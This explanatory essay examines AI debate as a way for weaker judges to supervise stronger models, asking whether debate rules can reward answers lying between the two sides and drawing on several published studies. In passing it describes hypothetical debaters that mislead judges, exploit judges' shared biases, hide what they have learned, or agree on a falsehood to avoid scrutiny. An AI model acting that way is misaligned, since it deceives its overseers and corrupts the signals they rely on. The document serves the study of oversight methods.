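# Can AI debate reward an answer that lies between the two sides?

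## How AI debate works and what an in-between answer is

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising an AI system that knows more than its supervisor. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge decides which one won. Developers can use the verdict to check an answer or to train the systems that gave it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used a form of it to train a language model on mathematics problems.

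Many AI debates end with a judge choosing between two answers. Sometimes the right answer lies between them, and a judge who can only pick a side cannot reward it. How serious this is depends on the debate's rules and on what "between" means.

### Why a weaker judge might manage

Developers train today's AI models partly on human feedback. A person scores or compares a model's outputs, and training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more common. This works as long as the person can tell good outputs from bad ones. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor check or train a more knowledgeable system. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) defines them as methods that use AI's growing abilities to keep human training signals accurate.

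Irving and colleagues motivate debate by considering tasks of increasing difficulty. A person can demonstrate some tasks. There are others they can't perform but can recognise when done well, such as a robot's backflip. On still harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for the person to see. A second AI system could point out a flaw, but its criticism may be wrong, so someone has to be able to rebut it, and someone has to be able to reply to the rebuttal, which leads to a debate as the exchange continues.

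The board game Go shows why debate might help. A beginner can't tell whether a champion program's move is good, but if two copies of the program play out the rest of the game, the beginner only has to count the score. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language post that accompanied the paper, compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses.

A harder case from the paper is a proof of several thousand pages, in mathematics that the judge has never seen. Alice claims that the first mistake is in a certain lemma. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they narrow the dispute to one small inference, which the judge can check without understanding all the words. The authors expect this example to make readers uneasy, and they don't claim to have shown that people can make such a check. Their whole argument depends on the claim that "it is harder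 to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

### One debate, from question to reward

Irving and colleagues use the running example "Where should I go on vacation?" One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. From these answers alone, the judge would probably favour Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. They continue with short statements until they reach a fixed limit or one of them resigns because they don't expect another statement to change the judge's mind. The debate doesn't end when the judge feels certain, because the judge may have felt sure of Bali after Bob's opening and sure of Alaska one statement later.

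The judge then names a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

By this point the judge has heard very little about holidays, and nothing about beaches or prices. The debate has followed one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. In the authors' view, one path can be enough if both debaters play well. Alice was free to attack Bali wherever it was weakest, so if Bob can answer the attack she chose, that is some evidence that he could also answer the ones she didn't choose. Later designs often build this narrowing into the rules. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a recursive debate, in which the debaters zoom in on one disputed part of the argument after another and the human judge rules only on the last and smallest part.

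Irving and colleagues argue that Alice should lose if she says "Wait, no...Hawaii!" on her second turn, because she has in effect conceded that Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. They admit that this rule would be unnatural among people, who learn from each other as they talk. But they are interested in fully trained debaters, and a fully trained Alice would have opened with Hawaii if it was the best answer. The example is awkward for anyone worried about in-between answers, because Alice is penalised for switching to one. Hawaii has the main attraction of each rival: it is warm, like Bali, and it is in the United States, like Alaska, so an American traveller needs no passport.

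The judge's verdict determines the debaters' rewards. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. In the simplest version, the result is a win or a loss. Irving and colleagues also suggest a graded version, in which the judge gives Alice any score *a* from −1 to 1 and Bob gets −*a*. When the only results are a win or a loss, a debater who is behind has a reason to gamble, perhaps by misleading the judge. Kenton and colleagues also use a graded reward in their 2026 training experiment. Their judge, a small AI model, votes eight times on the same exchange, and each debater's reward is its share of the votes. If Alice gets six of the eight votes, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The two rewards always add up to one, so the game is constant-sum rather than strictly zero-sum, but the incentives are the same.

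Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters, Alice and Bob, whenever both are honest, but thought that this made things worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty to apply in advance, and two debaters who share a reward could settle on statements that are consistent with each other but both false. The researchers want Alice to have a reason to expose Bob.

A learning algorithm uses the reward to adjust the model so that winning behaviour becomes more frequent in later debates. Usually one model plays both sides and so trains against itself. The hope is that training brings it close to an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither debater gains by changing its own strategy alone. If lying is harder than refuting lies, then at equilibrium both debaters should tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Buhl and colleagues, who sketch how a developer might argue that a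 debate-trained system is safe, require that no dishonest answer earn more reward than an honest one at equilibrium, and that debaters with realistic computing power be able to reach that equilibrium.

Irving and colleagues proved that debate with optimal play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the judge is limited to polynomial-time computation. A judge who checks answers directly can settle only problems in NP. They offer this result from complexity theory as an analogy, and it concerns yes-or-no problems, which have no in-between answers.

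After training, the debates are no longer needed. The system can state its answer, as it would have at the start of a debate, and stop there. The choice of verdict during training still matters to users who never see a debate, because if in-between answers never win, the system has a strong incentive to stop giving them.

### Who chooses the answers

People use the word "debate" for several different set-ups, and Hawaii fares differently in each.

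In an assigned-answer debate, each debater has to defend the answer they are given. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had two human debaters read a long story that the judge could not see. They gave the judge a question about the story with one correct and one incorrect answer, and randomly assigned each debater one of the answers. The judge gave each answer a probability, called a credence, and could revise it every round. Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final credence in that debater's answer. If the judge ends with 70 per cent on answer A and 30 per cent on B, A's defender scores about −0.5 and B's about −1.7. For comparison, the experimenters ran consultancies, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is the wrong one half the time.

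Irving and colleagues recommended fixed sides for experiments because honesty is the best strategy if the honest debater beats every liar, and human debaters without assigned sides might both tell the truth out of habit. Models tuned to be truthful might similarly drift towards a shared position. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) therefore required each debater to keep to a line of reasoning that fitted its side. With fixed sides in a holiday debate, Alice has to defend Alaska and Bob has to defend Bali, so no one argues for Hawaii.

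The 2018 proposal is a free-answer debate, in which Alice and Bob choose what they defend. Either or both may open with Hawaii, because the rules allow identical answers. If their answers are identical, they compete over who tells the judge more that is true and useful. The "open debate" of Kenton and colleagues in 2024 is only partly free. One debater defends the answer it would have given unprompted, and the other has to oppose it. The experimenters had also cut every multiple-choice question down to the correct option and one random incorrect option, so the first debater had only two answers to choose from.

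In a single-claim debate, the debaters argue about only one proposed answer. In the 2026 training experiment at Google DeepMind, Alice writes a solution to a mathematics problem, Bob criticises it without having to supply a better one, and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic can also agree with the proposed answer. Both debaters can then win, or both lose, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Under single-claim rules, the judge might hear only the claim that Hawaii is the best destination, and Bob could criticise it without mentioning Bali.

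### Four kinds of in-between answer

An in-between answer is one that neither side defends. It takes a middle value, adds a condition, or combines parts of both sides' answers. A practical compromise can look similar, but it is judged by a different standard.

One kind of in-between answer is a middle value on a scale. Two neighbours guess what a house will sell for. One says £300,000, the other £400,000, and it sells for £340,000. Both are wrong, and a judge who must pick one of them can do no better than name the closer guess, £300,000, which is still £40,000 too low. That error doesn't matter if the judge is only ranking the neighbours, but it is costly if the judge bases a mortgage on that price.

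A conditional answer changes with the case. For example, a medicine may be safe for adults but not for children. A flat yes or no would then be wrong for some patients, and the answer that is right for more patients may still be the more dangerous one. The holiday example could also have a conditional answer, though Irving and colleagues don't use it this way. In the example, Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer and it is currently February, so "Bali now, Alaska in July" may be better advice than either place alone.

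Other in-between answers combine parts of both sides. For example, a car leaves the road on a bend. One witness blames the worn brakes and the other blames the driver's speed, but the car would have made the bend if either the brakes had been sound or the driver had been going slower. Each witness is right about what contributed and wrong only if he adds that nothing else did. Irving and colleagues raise a closely related worry about their own proposal, that many judgements require a person to combine several lines of evidence, while a debate explores one. They suggest that one debater should summarise all the evidence and the other should attack any part of the summary. They think this works where the considerations simply add up, and are unsure about other cases. The brakes and the speed don't simply add up, since neither would have caused the accident without the other.

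Finally, two flatmates share a thermostat. One wants 18 degrees, the other wants 22, and they settle on 20. Like the house price, 20 lies between two numbers, but there is no true temperature for it to approximate. It is a good settlement if both can live with it and a bad one if, for example, one of them has a medical need for 22. A judge of such a question weighs interests as well as claims of fact. Researchers disagree on whether debate should take on such questions. Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgements from the setting of their safety argument, while Kenton and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, list value judgements and trade-offs among the tasks that most need such oversight.

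### Doubt, and answers from somewhere else

A number in the middle can mean either an in-between answer or doubt about which side is right. Someone who gives a coin hidden under a cup a 50 per cent chance of being heads is unsure which side is up, not claiming that it is standing on its edge. Similarly, a judge in the experiment of Michael and colleagues who reports 70 per cent on one answer thinks that answer is probably right, and has no way to report that the truth is a mixture. Alice's reward of 0.75 means that six of the eight votes went her way, not that the judge found her solution three-quarters correct.

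A debater can also argue that the question is too hard to settle. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward this when the debater makes a good case for it, because otherwise debate would produce confident errors on hard questions. Alice might argue that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare. Bob would then have to find an advantage of Bali that the judge thinks no advantage of Alaska offsets. If Alice wins, the judge has learned that the comparison can't be made with confidence, not that the best destination lies partway between the two.

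Sometimes the right answer is neither of the two sides nor anything between them. Suppose two brothers argue about whether the scratching in the roof is the pipes or the wind, when it is a squirrel. A judge who must choose between pipes and wind will be wrong here too, but allowing in-between answers wouldn't help, because a squirrel isn't a middle value, a condition or a combination. Cases like this count against closed lists of options in general, but they don't particularly support in-between answers.

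### Contraries, contradictories and two opposite errors

Logicians distinguish two ways in which statements can be opposed. When two statements are contradictories, exactly one is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that either she is sitting or she is not sitting. Contraries cannot both be true, but they can both be false, like the encyclopedia's "He is happy" and "He is sad." In an example from Macagno and Walton (2010), one person calls a pen black all over and another calls it green all over, and both are wrong if the pen is red.

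"Alaska is the best destination" and "Bali is the best destination" are contraries, meaning that they can't both be true but can both be false, as they are if Hawaii is the best. "Alaska is the best destination" and "Alaska is not the best destination" are contradictories, so exactly one of them is true, though learning that it's the second doesn't tell you where to go. Assigned-answer debates usually set contraries against each other, while in a single-claim debate the judge decides between contradictories.

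A false dilemma is the error of treating two options as the only ones when others exist, often by mistaking contraries, which can both be false, for contradictories, one of which must be true. The article *False Dilemma* warns against accepting conclusions drawn from "prearranged alternatives" when others are possible. An experimenter who has made sure that one of two answers is correct avoids this error, but someone who writes two answers to a question from ordinary life and has a judge choose between them may well commit it.

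The opposite error, called the argument to moderation, is to assume an answer is true because it lies between two opposing ones. If one pupil says seven times eight is 56 and another says 58, their disagreement is no reason to believe 57.

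## The view that picking one of two sides misses the middle

The two answers in an assigned-answer debate usually can't both be true but can both be false, and the judge has to pick one anyway. The objection is that when the truth lies between the two answers, the judge can't reward it, however good the judge is.

### The missing option

A judge in such a debate may reason that either Alice's answer or Bob's is right, and that Bob's must be right because Bob has shown that Alice's is wrong. Logicians call this pattern a disjunctive syllogism, and it is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Tomić (2021), in *The Distinction Between False Dilemma and False Disjunctive Syllogism*, explains how a valid argument of this kind can still mislead. In one of her examples, a physician must prescribe pills or the symptoms will remain. The symptoms must not remain, so the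 physician should prescribe pills. The mistake is in the first premise, which leaves out other options that might have cured the patient, such as exercise or less stress.

Tomić distinguishes this from a false dilemma proper, in which both options lead to an unwelcome result. For example, someone thinks that if she confronts her boss about treating a colleague unfairly, he will continue out of spite, and if she keeps quiet, he will continue because nobody has challenged him. She has forgotten that she could go to human resources. Textbooks often confuse the two mistakes, and Conces and Walters (2023) complain that extra names such as "false dichotomy" and "either-or fallacy" add to the confusion.

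The disjunctive syllogism is more relevant here because debaters can win by refuting the other side. Any successful argument against Alice's answer supports Bob's if the list of answers is complete, but if it's incomplete, Bob can refute Alice completely and still be wrong. Tomić also recommends the obvious remedy, which is for a critic to name the missing option. But in an assigned-answer debate, the two participants who know enough to do this must each defend another answer.

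Lewiński (2013), in *Polylogical fallacies*, argues that the fault lies in the rules of the discussion. Two speakers can cover both sides of a yes-or-no question, but an open question such as "Who should govern Egypt?" has many possible answers. In Egypt's 2012 presidential election, Morsi, of the Muslim Brotherhood, and Shafiq, an official of the fallen Mubarak regime, each argued as if the other were the only alternative. A third candidate, Sabahy, opposed both the old regime and the Islamists. His position combined Shafiq's secularism with Morsi's opposition to the regime. A debate between Morsi and Shafiq would have left that position out, even if both had argued without error.

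Lewiński says that two arguers who discuss only two contrary positions, when others are available, are already caught in a false dilemma. This seems too strong. In another of his examples, one traveller suggests a sixteen-hour flight for €800, a second finds a fourteen-hour flight at the same price, and a third finds one that takes twelve hours. The second traveller was right that fourteen hours is better than sixteen. The group would go wrong only if it booked that flight because it was better than the first.

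Macagno and Walton warn that reasonable arguments from opposites are often hard to distinguish from fallacious ones, because so much depends on interpretation. A debate's verdict also depends on how it is interpreted. A developer may reasonably take "Bob wins" to mean that Bob's answer is better than Alice's, but would be mistaken to take it to mean that Bob's answer is correct.

### Twenty, eighty and fifty

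Suppose a factory wants to know how many of 100 known defects its inspection test catches. The true figure is 50, but the rules require Alice to defend 20 and Bob to defend 80. Alice shows the judge 25 defects, of which the test caught 5. Bob shows 25 others, of which it caught 20. Both are telling the truth, and the catch rate in each sample matches the debater's assigned answer. The test also caught 25 of the remaining 50 defects, but neither debater has a reason to mention those.

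Even if the judge works out for herself that the test catches 50 and wants to name the more accurate answer, she has no basis for choosing, because both answers are off by 30. The factory will get a wrong figure either way. A longer debate or a cleverer judge wouldn't help, since this judge already knows the right figure and only lacks a way to report it.

Suppose instead that there is no exact tie because the test catches 55 defects. The judge names 80, which is off by 25, over 20, which is off by 35. She is correct by her own standard, but the factory concludes that its test is much better than it is. More generally, when two answers *a* and *b* lie on a scale, a perfect judge's verdict depends only on which side of the midpoint, (*a* + *b*)/2, the truth falls. A test that catches 51 defects gets the same verdict as one that catches 79. When the truth lies between the two answers, the error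 is largest at the midpoint, where it is half the distance between them.

The effect on an AI system depends on how the developer uses the verdict. If she treats the winning answer as correct and trains a model to give it, the model learns to say 80 when it should say 55. If she rewards the winning debater instead, the effect is less direct. Bob didn't choose to defend 80, so winning can't teach him to choose it. But he can learn that his arguments for 80 worked, including his selection of a flattering quarter of the defects, so this also rewards overstatement.

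Bob might still mention the right number. If he knows that the judge will pick the closer answer, his best argument is to prove that the true figure is 55 and point out that this is nearer to 80 than to 20. Anyone who read the transcript would then learn the true figure, though the developer would still record a win for 80. If the judge is instead told to say which answer is correct, Bob loses this incentive, because admitting that the figure is 55 would mean admitting that his own answer is wrong.

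The judge's errors go in both directions. It would understate a test that catches 45 defects, for example, by choosing 20. Over many tests, the overstatements and understatements might cancel out, but a factory with only one test would still get a wrong figure. A model that learned from these verdicts would also learn to call every middling test either very good or very bad.

When the answers are numbers, the developer can reduce the error by holding more debates. Suppose the truth is 55 and 80 has beaten 20. She can then set 50 against 80, the judge will pick 50, and the error shrinks from 25 to 5. Further rounds can shrink it as far as she likes. Choosing between two answers is therefore harmless if someone keeps proposing better ones. On a scale, anybody can do that, because finding a halfway point takes no knowledge of the subject. It's much harder with the car that left the road because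 of both its worn brakes and the driver's speed. "The brakes" and "the speed" have no halfway point, so somebody has to think of the combined explanation before the judge can choose it. The judge also can't measure which of the two is closer to the truth.

The judge could also be stricter and decide a debate only when one side has given positive proof of its position, a fallback that Michael and colleagues mention. Bob could then no longer win with 80 just by refuting 20. Since nobody can prove either figure, neither side would win, and the factory would avoid a wrong number but still not have the right one. Michael and colleagues note that this gives up some of the power of the original proposal, in which a debater's failure to refute a claim counts as evidence for it.

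### The rule against switching

A debater who sees that the truth lies between the two sides might want to adopt that position, but under the 2018 rules a debater who switches arguments loses. A small experiment by Irving and colleagues shows the benefit of such a commitment rule.

The experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Two AI debaters, one honest and one lying, could see the whole image. The judge, a small neural network, saw only the four or six pixels that the debaters revealed one at a time. In the version with commitment, each debater named a digit at the start, and the judge decided only which of those two better fitted the revealed pixels. In the version without commitment, the judge could choose any of the ten digits, and the liar won if the judge chose a wrong one.

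| Pixels revealed | Honest debater wins, with commitment | Honest debater wins, without commitment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Without commitment, a liar can wait to see which pixels are showing and then steer the judge towards whichever wrong digit best fits those pixels. Commitment prevents this by holding the liar to one answer. Irving and colleagues call commitment crucial to these results. They connect it to their wider argument that debates can be short, because there are fewer possible arguments to cover if debaters declare in advance what they will argue.

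So the rule has a benefit, but the experiment couldn't measure how much it harms honest debaters, because the honest debater always named the right digit at the start and never needed to change it. Suppose Alice is free to choose her answer and opens with 20 because she has seen only one bad batch. Bob's evidence then convinces her that the figure is 50. She loses if she admits this but might still win if she keeps defending 20, so the rule gives her a reason to hide what she has learned.

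Irving and colleagues defended the rule against switching answers by arguing that a fully trained debater would have opened with its best answer. This is reasonable if Alice is allowed to open with 50. In an assigned-answer debate, she may have known the true figure from the beginning but had to defend 20 anyway. Their argument therefore doesn't justify forbidding switching when the developer assigns the answers.

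### Experiments with the right answer on the list

Assigned-answer debate has done well in experiments, which might suggest that the problem is minor. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debating team, as debaters and judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories averaging about 28,000 characters, and the debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. In 154 debates between people, the judges chose the correct answer 84 per cent of the time. In 96 consultancies, where the judge heard from only one adviser, they did so 74 per cent of the time. When GPT-4, an OpenAI model, argued instead of people, judges were right in 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies, which was not a significant difference.

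Khan, Hughes and colleagues got a better result with AI debaters on questions from the same collection in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). In their three-round debates, GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and a model selected the most persuasive one.

| Who judged | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
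| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also found that AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Newer models are far more capable than the ones tested, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. How the researchers chose the questions matters more here.

Each question came with four answers. For the debates, both teams kept the correct answer and the wrong answer that earlier readers had judged most tempting. They used only questions that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly after reading the story, and Khan and colleagues also required those readers to have rated the answer unambiguous. In every debate, one of the two answers was therefore meant to be right, so a judge who picked the better answer also picked the right one.

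Michael and colleagues wanted to know whether a judge could recognise the truth, so they sensibly assigned one debater the correct answer in every debate. Kenton and colleagues also included a correct answer among the options in their 2024 experiments. Neither team could therefore have detected the problem with in-between answers. That would have required questions on which both assigned answers were wrong and the truth lay between them, and a way to score a judge who had no correct verdict to give.

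A few doubtful questions got through anyway. After each debate, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters how correct the official answer was. The debaters called it completely ambiguous or arguable 10 per cent of the time, and rated it worse than that another 3 per cent. The judge still had to divide her credence between the same two answers, and her score depended on which one the question writer had marked as correct. The researchers acknowledge that the judge must then work out what the question writer had in mind. They also suggest that debaters who thought the official answer was wrong may still have guessed that it was the intended one. The researchers traced 13 per cent of judges' mistakes in debates between people at least partly to bad questions, meaning those with a false presupposition or a plainly wrong official answer.

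A real user's question has no answer key, so there is no question writer whose intended answer must be guessed. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters may then need to learn more about what the user wants before they commit to an answer. This would differ from debates in which each side is assigned an answer.

Khan and colleagues found that their AI debaters often conceded when they had to argue for the wrong answer. The researchers treated this as a bias and reduced it by choosing tempting wrong answers and rewriting the debaters' instructions. This makes sense when the other side has the right answer, since a debate where one side gives up immediately doesn't test the judge. But when both sides have wrong answers, a debater who concedes may be the only one to tell the judge so.

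### What an even credence means

The judge may not need to pick a side. Judges in the study by Michael and colleagues reported credences, and human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues could give any confidence from 5 to 95 per cent. The judge who knows that the inspection test catches 50 defects could therefore put 50 per cent on each answer, which looks like a way to say that the right answer is halfway between them.

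Suppose a second factory owns either an old machine that catches 20 defects in 100 or a new one that catches 80, and the judge doesn't know which. She also reports 50 per cent on each answer, but she means that one of them is right and she can't tell which. The judge at the first factory means that neither is right and the truth is halfway between them. A developer who receives only the two credences can't tell which of these a judge means.

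The difference matters for what to do next. Someone should read the label on the machine at the second factory, but there is nothing left to find out at the first. Averaging the two answers, weighted by the judge's credences, gives 50 in both cases. That is right for the first factory, but everyone involved knows it is false for the second.

A developer could ask judges to use their credences to show where the answer falls on the scale. A judge who thought the true figure was 55 would then put about 58 per cent on 80 and 42 per cent on 20, which averages 55. This might work for numbers, but it would need a different scoring rule. Michael and colleagues score the judge by the base-2 logarithm of her credence in the answer marked correct, with a small deduction for each extra round. If they marked 80 as correct because it was closer, a judge who was sure of 55 would do best to put everything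 on 80. Leaving aside the deduction, she would score 0, while a judge who followed the convention and reported 58 per cent would score about −0.78. The rule rewards judges for reporting honestly which answer they expect to be marked correct, even when they think the true figure lies between the two. If the true figure were exactly 50, neither answer would be closer, so the experimenter could not mark one as correct on that basis.

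The convention would not help with the car accident either. If a judge put 50 per cent on the brakes and 50 per cent on the speed, she might mean that one or the other caused the accident, or that each was half to blame. Both readings are wrong, because the accident would not have happened without both causes.

Equal credences have one advantage over a forced choice. Under the debaters' version of the same scoring rule, Alice and Bob would each score −1, so the developer wouldn't reward 80 over 20 or 20 over 80. That is better than training a model on the result of a coin toss. But the developer still wouldn't reward 50, because neither debater defended it.

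Michael and colleagues treat low confidence as a sign of doubt. They hope that when the arguments become too complicated to follow, the judge will report her uncertainty instead of confidently choosing the wrong side. Khan and colleagues show how a developer might use such reports. In debates that people judged from a finished transcript, they discarded every judgement made with less than 75 per cent confidence. This left 65 per cent of the questions, and on those the judges were right 94 per cent of the time. The filter is useful when one of the two answers is correct, but at the two factories it would discard the judgements of both the judge who knew the answer was 50 and the judge who didn't know which machine she was looking at.

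## The view that debaters free to choose their answers will find the middle

The 2018 rules let debaters choose their answers, so Alice and Bob don't have to say 20 and 80 when they debate the factory's inspection test. They earn reward only by winning, so if the judge would prefer the true figure of 50 to either of those answers, a debater should say 50.

### Why both debaters move to the middle

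Irving and colleagues make the basic argument with the holiday question. Suppose the judge can rank any two destinations. If Alice doesn't open with the best one, Bob can name a better one and win. Alice therefore has to open with the best answer, whether it is extreme or in between, so she should say Hawaii or "Bali now, Alaska in July" if either is the best.

When the answers lie on a scale, the argument still works even if the debaters can't predict the judge perfectly. Suppose the judge forms a final estimate of how many defects the test catches, then picks whichever answer is closer to it. Alice and Bob don't know what her estimate will be, but we can reasonably assume they have the same expectations about it if they are two copies of one model. Let *m* be the median of the estimates they expect, so they think her estimate is as likely to fall above *m* as below it.

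If Bob answers *m* and Alice answers a higher number, *a*, she wins only if the estimate falls above the midpoint, (*a* + *m*)/2. The midpoint is higher than *m*, so she wins less than half the time. The same reasoning applies if she answers lower than *m*. Her best choice is to answer *m* too, which gives her an even chance. The same is true for Bob, so both answering *m* is an equilibrium. This is the only equilibrium as long as the estimate can fall close to *m* on either side, because a debater who answers anything else gives the opponent a better than even chance.

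Suppose the median is 50, the estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, and Bob answers 50.

| Alice's answer | Alice wins if the estimate is above | Her chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | (tie) | 50% |
| 52 | 51 | 46% |
| 60 | 55 | 31% |
| 80 | 65 | 7% |

Economists use the same reasoning to explain why two candidates in an election both court the median voter.

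The debaters may take a while to reach the middle. If Bob is still answering 80 early in training, Alice would win 93 per cent of the time with 50, but almost every time with 79. Bob's best reply is then 78, and they undercut each other until they reach 50. This also requires that they care only about winning. A debater who wanted the factory to hear a high figure might accept a lower chance of winning in exchange for a higher answer, as a union might in a pay dispute.

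Free choice can also help with answers that don't lie on a scale. Bob can beat "the brakes" with "the brakes and the speed together" if he thinks of it and the judge sees that it is better. But when the judge is hard to predict, there may be no safe answer. Suppose she is equally likely to end up with any of three rankings: Alaska, Bali, Hawaii; Bali, Hawaii, Alaska; or Hawaii, Alaska, Bali. Then Alaska beats Bali, Bali beats Hawaii, and Hawaii beats Alaska, each two times out of three, so whichever place Alice picks, Bob can pick one that is more likely to win.

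### The judge's median may not be the truth

The debaters converge on the median of the estimates they expect from the judge, which may be far from the truth. Suppose the true figure is still 50, but the judge thinks highly of the test's manufacturer, so her final estimate will be around 70, with the same spread as before. Both debaters should now say 70. If Alice says 50 against Bob's 70, she wins only when the estimate falls below 60, which happens about 16 per cent of the time.

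Irving and colleagues suggest that a majority vote of several judges may be better than a single judge. A vote would make the verdict more predictable, but it wouldn't correct a bias that the judges share. If a panel reduced the spread from 10 to 5 and left the median at 70, Alice's honest answer would win only about 2 per cent of the time. A panel helps more if its members have different biases. Carro and colleagues mention recent work in which judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, a risk that diverse juries may reduce.

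The case for free choice therefore depends on whether the arguments bring the judge to the truth. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied this with a mathematical model. Two debaters know everything about the world. They simultaneously answer a question with a number from 0 to 1, then take turns for *N* rounds, each revealing one fact per round. The judge can check the facts, so the model leaves out lies about them. She updates her beliefs correctly on each fact, but ignores the fact that the debaters chose what to show her. If her final estimate is *x*, and Alice and Bob answered *a* and *b*, Alice's reward is:

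|*x* − *b*| − |*x* − *a*|

Bob's reward is the negative of this. Each debater therefore loses reward the farther their own answer is from the judge's estimate, and gains reward the farther away the other's answer is. The reward depends on the margin, not only on who wins. If the debaters couldn't influence *x*, Alice would do best by answering with its median whatever Bob said, so she would no longer prefer 79 to 50 when Bob says 80.

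In the model, the debater with the higher answer chooses facts that push the judge's estimate up, and the other chooses facts that push it down. The second speaker has an edge, so the final estimate may depend on the speaking order. Kovařík and Carey prove that if the order is random, the best answers are exactly those between the two possible final estimates, inclusive. This result gives no special status to the truth, which is the only best answer if the judge will reach it in either order.

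That happens when the question depends on no more than *N* facts. Either debater can then reveal all of them, whatever the other does, so the judge must reach the truth and both debaters should give the true answer. An exact count for the factory depends on 100 defects, so guaranteeing the correct count this way would take 100 turns each.

### A middle answer to a yes-or-no question

The result can be very different when the answer depends on one more fact than the honest debater can show. For example, suppose a staircase lamp has two switches and is on when exactly one of them is up. The judge can't see the lamp and thinks each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Each debater may show her one thing. The lamp is on, so the true answer is 1. Alice answers 1 and shows the judge the upper switch. Bob answers ½ and shows her the carpet, which is irrelevant. The judge can't learn anything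 about the lamp from one switch alone, so her estimate stays at ½. Bob's answer matches her estimate and Alice's is off by ½, so Bob wins.

Both debaters, free to choose their answers, should therefore answer ½, although the lamp must be either on or off. This is a small version of an example from Kovařík and Carey, in which the expected error is one half. The answer ½ accurately reflects the judge's doubt, just as 50 did for the factory that owned either an old machine or a new one, but it is the wrong answer to whether the lamp is on. A developer who rewarded it would be training the system to hide what it knows.

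The model does better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence for and against a claim. Each debater then shows the strongest pieces on one side, the speaking order makes no difference, and there is a single best answer. Suppose the judge begins with even odds. One strong piece of evidence for the claim multiplies the odds by four, and each of three weaker pieces against it halves them. Together they give odds of 1 to 2, or a probability of 33 per cent. In a one-round debate, the judge hears only the strong piece and one weak one, so both debaters should answer 67 per cent. With two rounds they should answer 50 per cent, and with three rounds 33 per cent. Short debates favour the side with the best single argument, even if the other side has the better case overall.

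Kovařík and Carey also say that if reversing the speaking order changes the debaters' rewards by a lot, the debate is probably far from finding the truth. This test would not catch the problem in the lamp example, though, because the judge ends up at ½ in either order.

Real debaters can do more than reveal facts one at a time. Alice could claim that the upper switch is up and the lower one is down. Bob would have to say which part is false, and the judge could check just that part. Broad claims like this commit a debater to something the other side can attack, and Kovařík and Carey say they seem critical to the success of debate. Recursive debate builds on the same idea.

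### Rational debaters who answer in turn

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) analyses a game in which debaters answer one after another, each hearing the earlier answers. If they all agree, there is no debate and the user must accept their answer. Otherwise, each debater presents evidence for its answer over several rounds. After that, the user picks the answer that seems most likely. Debaters earn reward when the user picks their answer, and they may also slightly prefer the user to be right or to be wrong.

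With two debaters, the outcome depends on which answer is easier to support. Suppose it is the true one. If Alice tells the truth, Bob can agree and share the reward, or disagree and lose. If Alice lies, Bob can tell the truth and win. Both therefore tell the truth. If the false answer is easier to support, the same reasoning leads both to give that one. A slight preference for the user to be right or wrong doesn't change either result.

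A third debater changes this, because three can't split evenly between two answers. One answer always has more debaters presenting evidence for it, so a small difference in the strength of the evidence no longer matters, and the debaters' slight preference decides the result. If all three would rather the user were wrong, they all give the false answer, even when the truth is easier to support.

Sornwanee proves these results only for questions with two possible answers, which leaves out in-between answers. With two debaters, however, the same steps would work if the possible answers were 20, 50 and 80. If 50 is true and easiest to support, anyone who says 20 or 80 loses to a debater who says 50. The paper therefore doesn't change Kovařík and Carey's finding that two debaters choose the answer the judge will end up believing. But it makes the danger of agreement clearer, because two debaters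 who agree on a falsehood never have to present evidence for it.

### When both debaters give the same answer

If free choice works as intended, Alice and Bob often give the same answer, and the judge has nothing to choose between. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raised this problem in a 2020 online discussion about how to judge AI debates. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, had argued that honest answers from both debaters were the equilibrium if the judge picks the answer she thinks more likely to be true and tosses a coin when the two seem about equally likely. Kosoy also described a graded version, in which the judge gives each answer a probability and each debater's reward is the probability of its own answer minus the probability of the other's.

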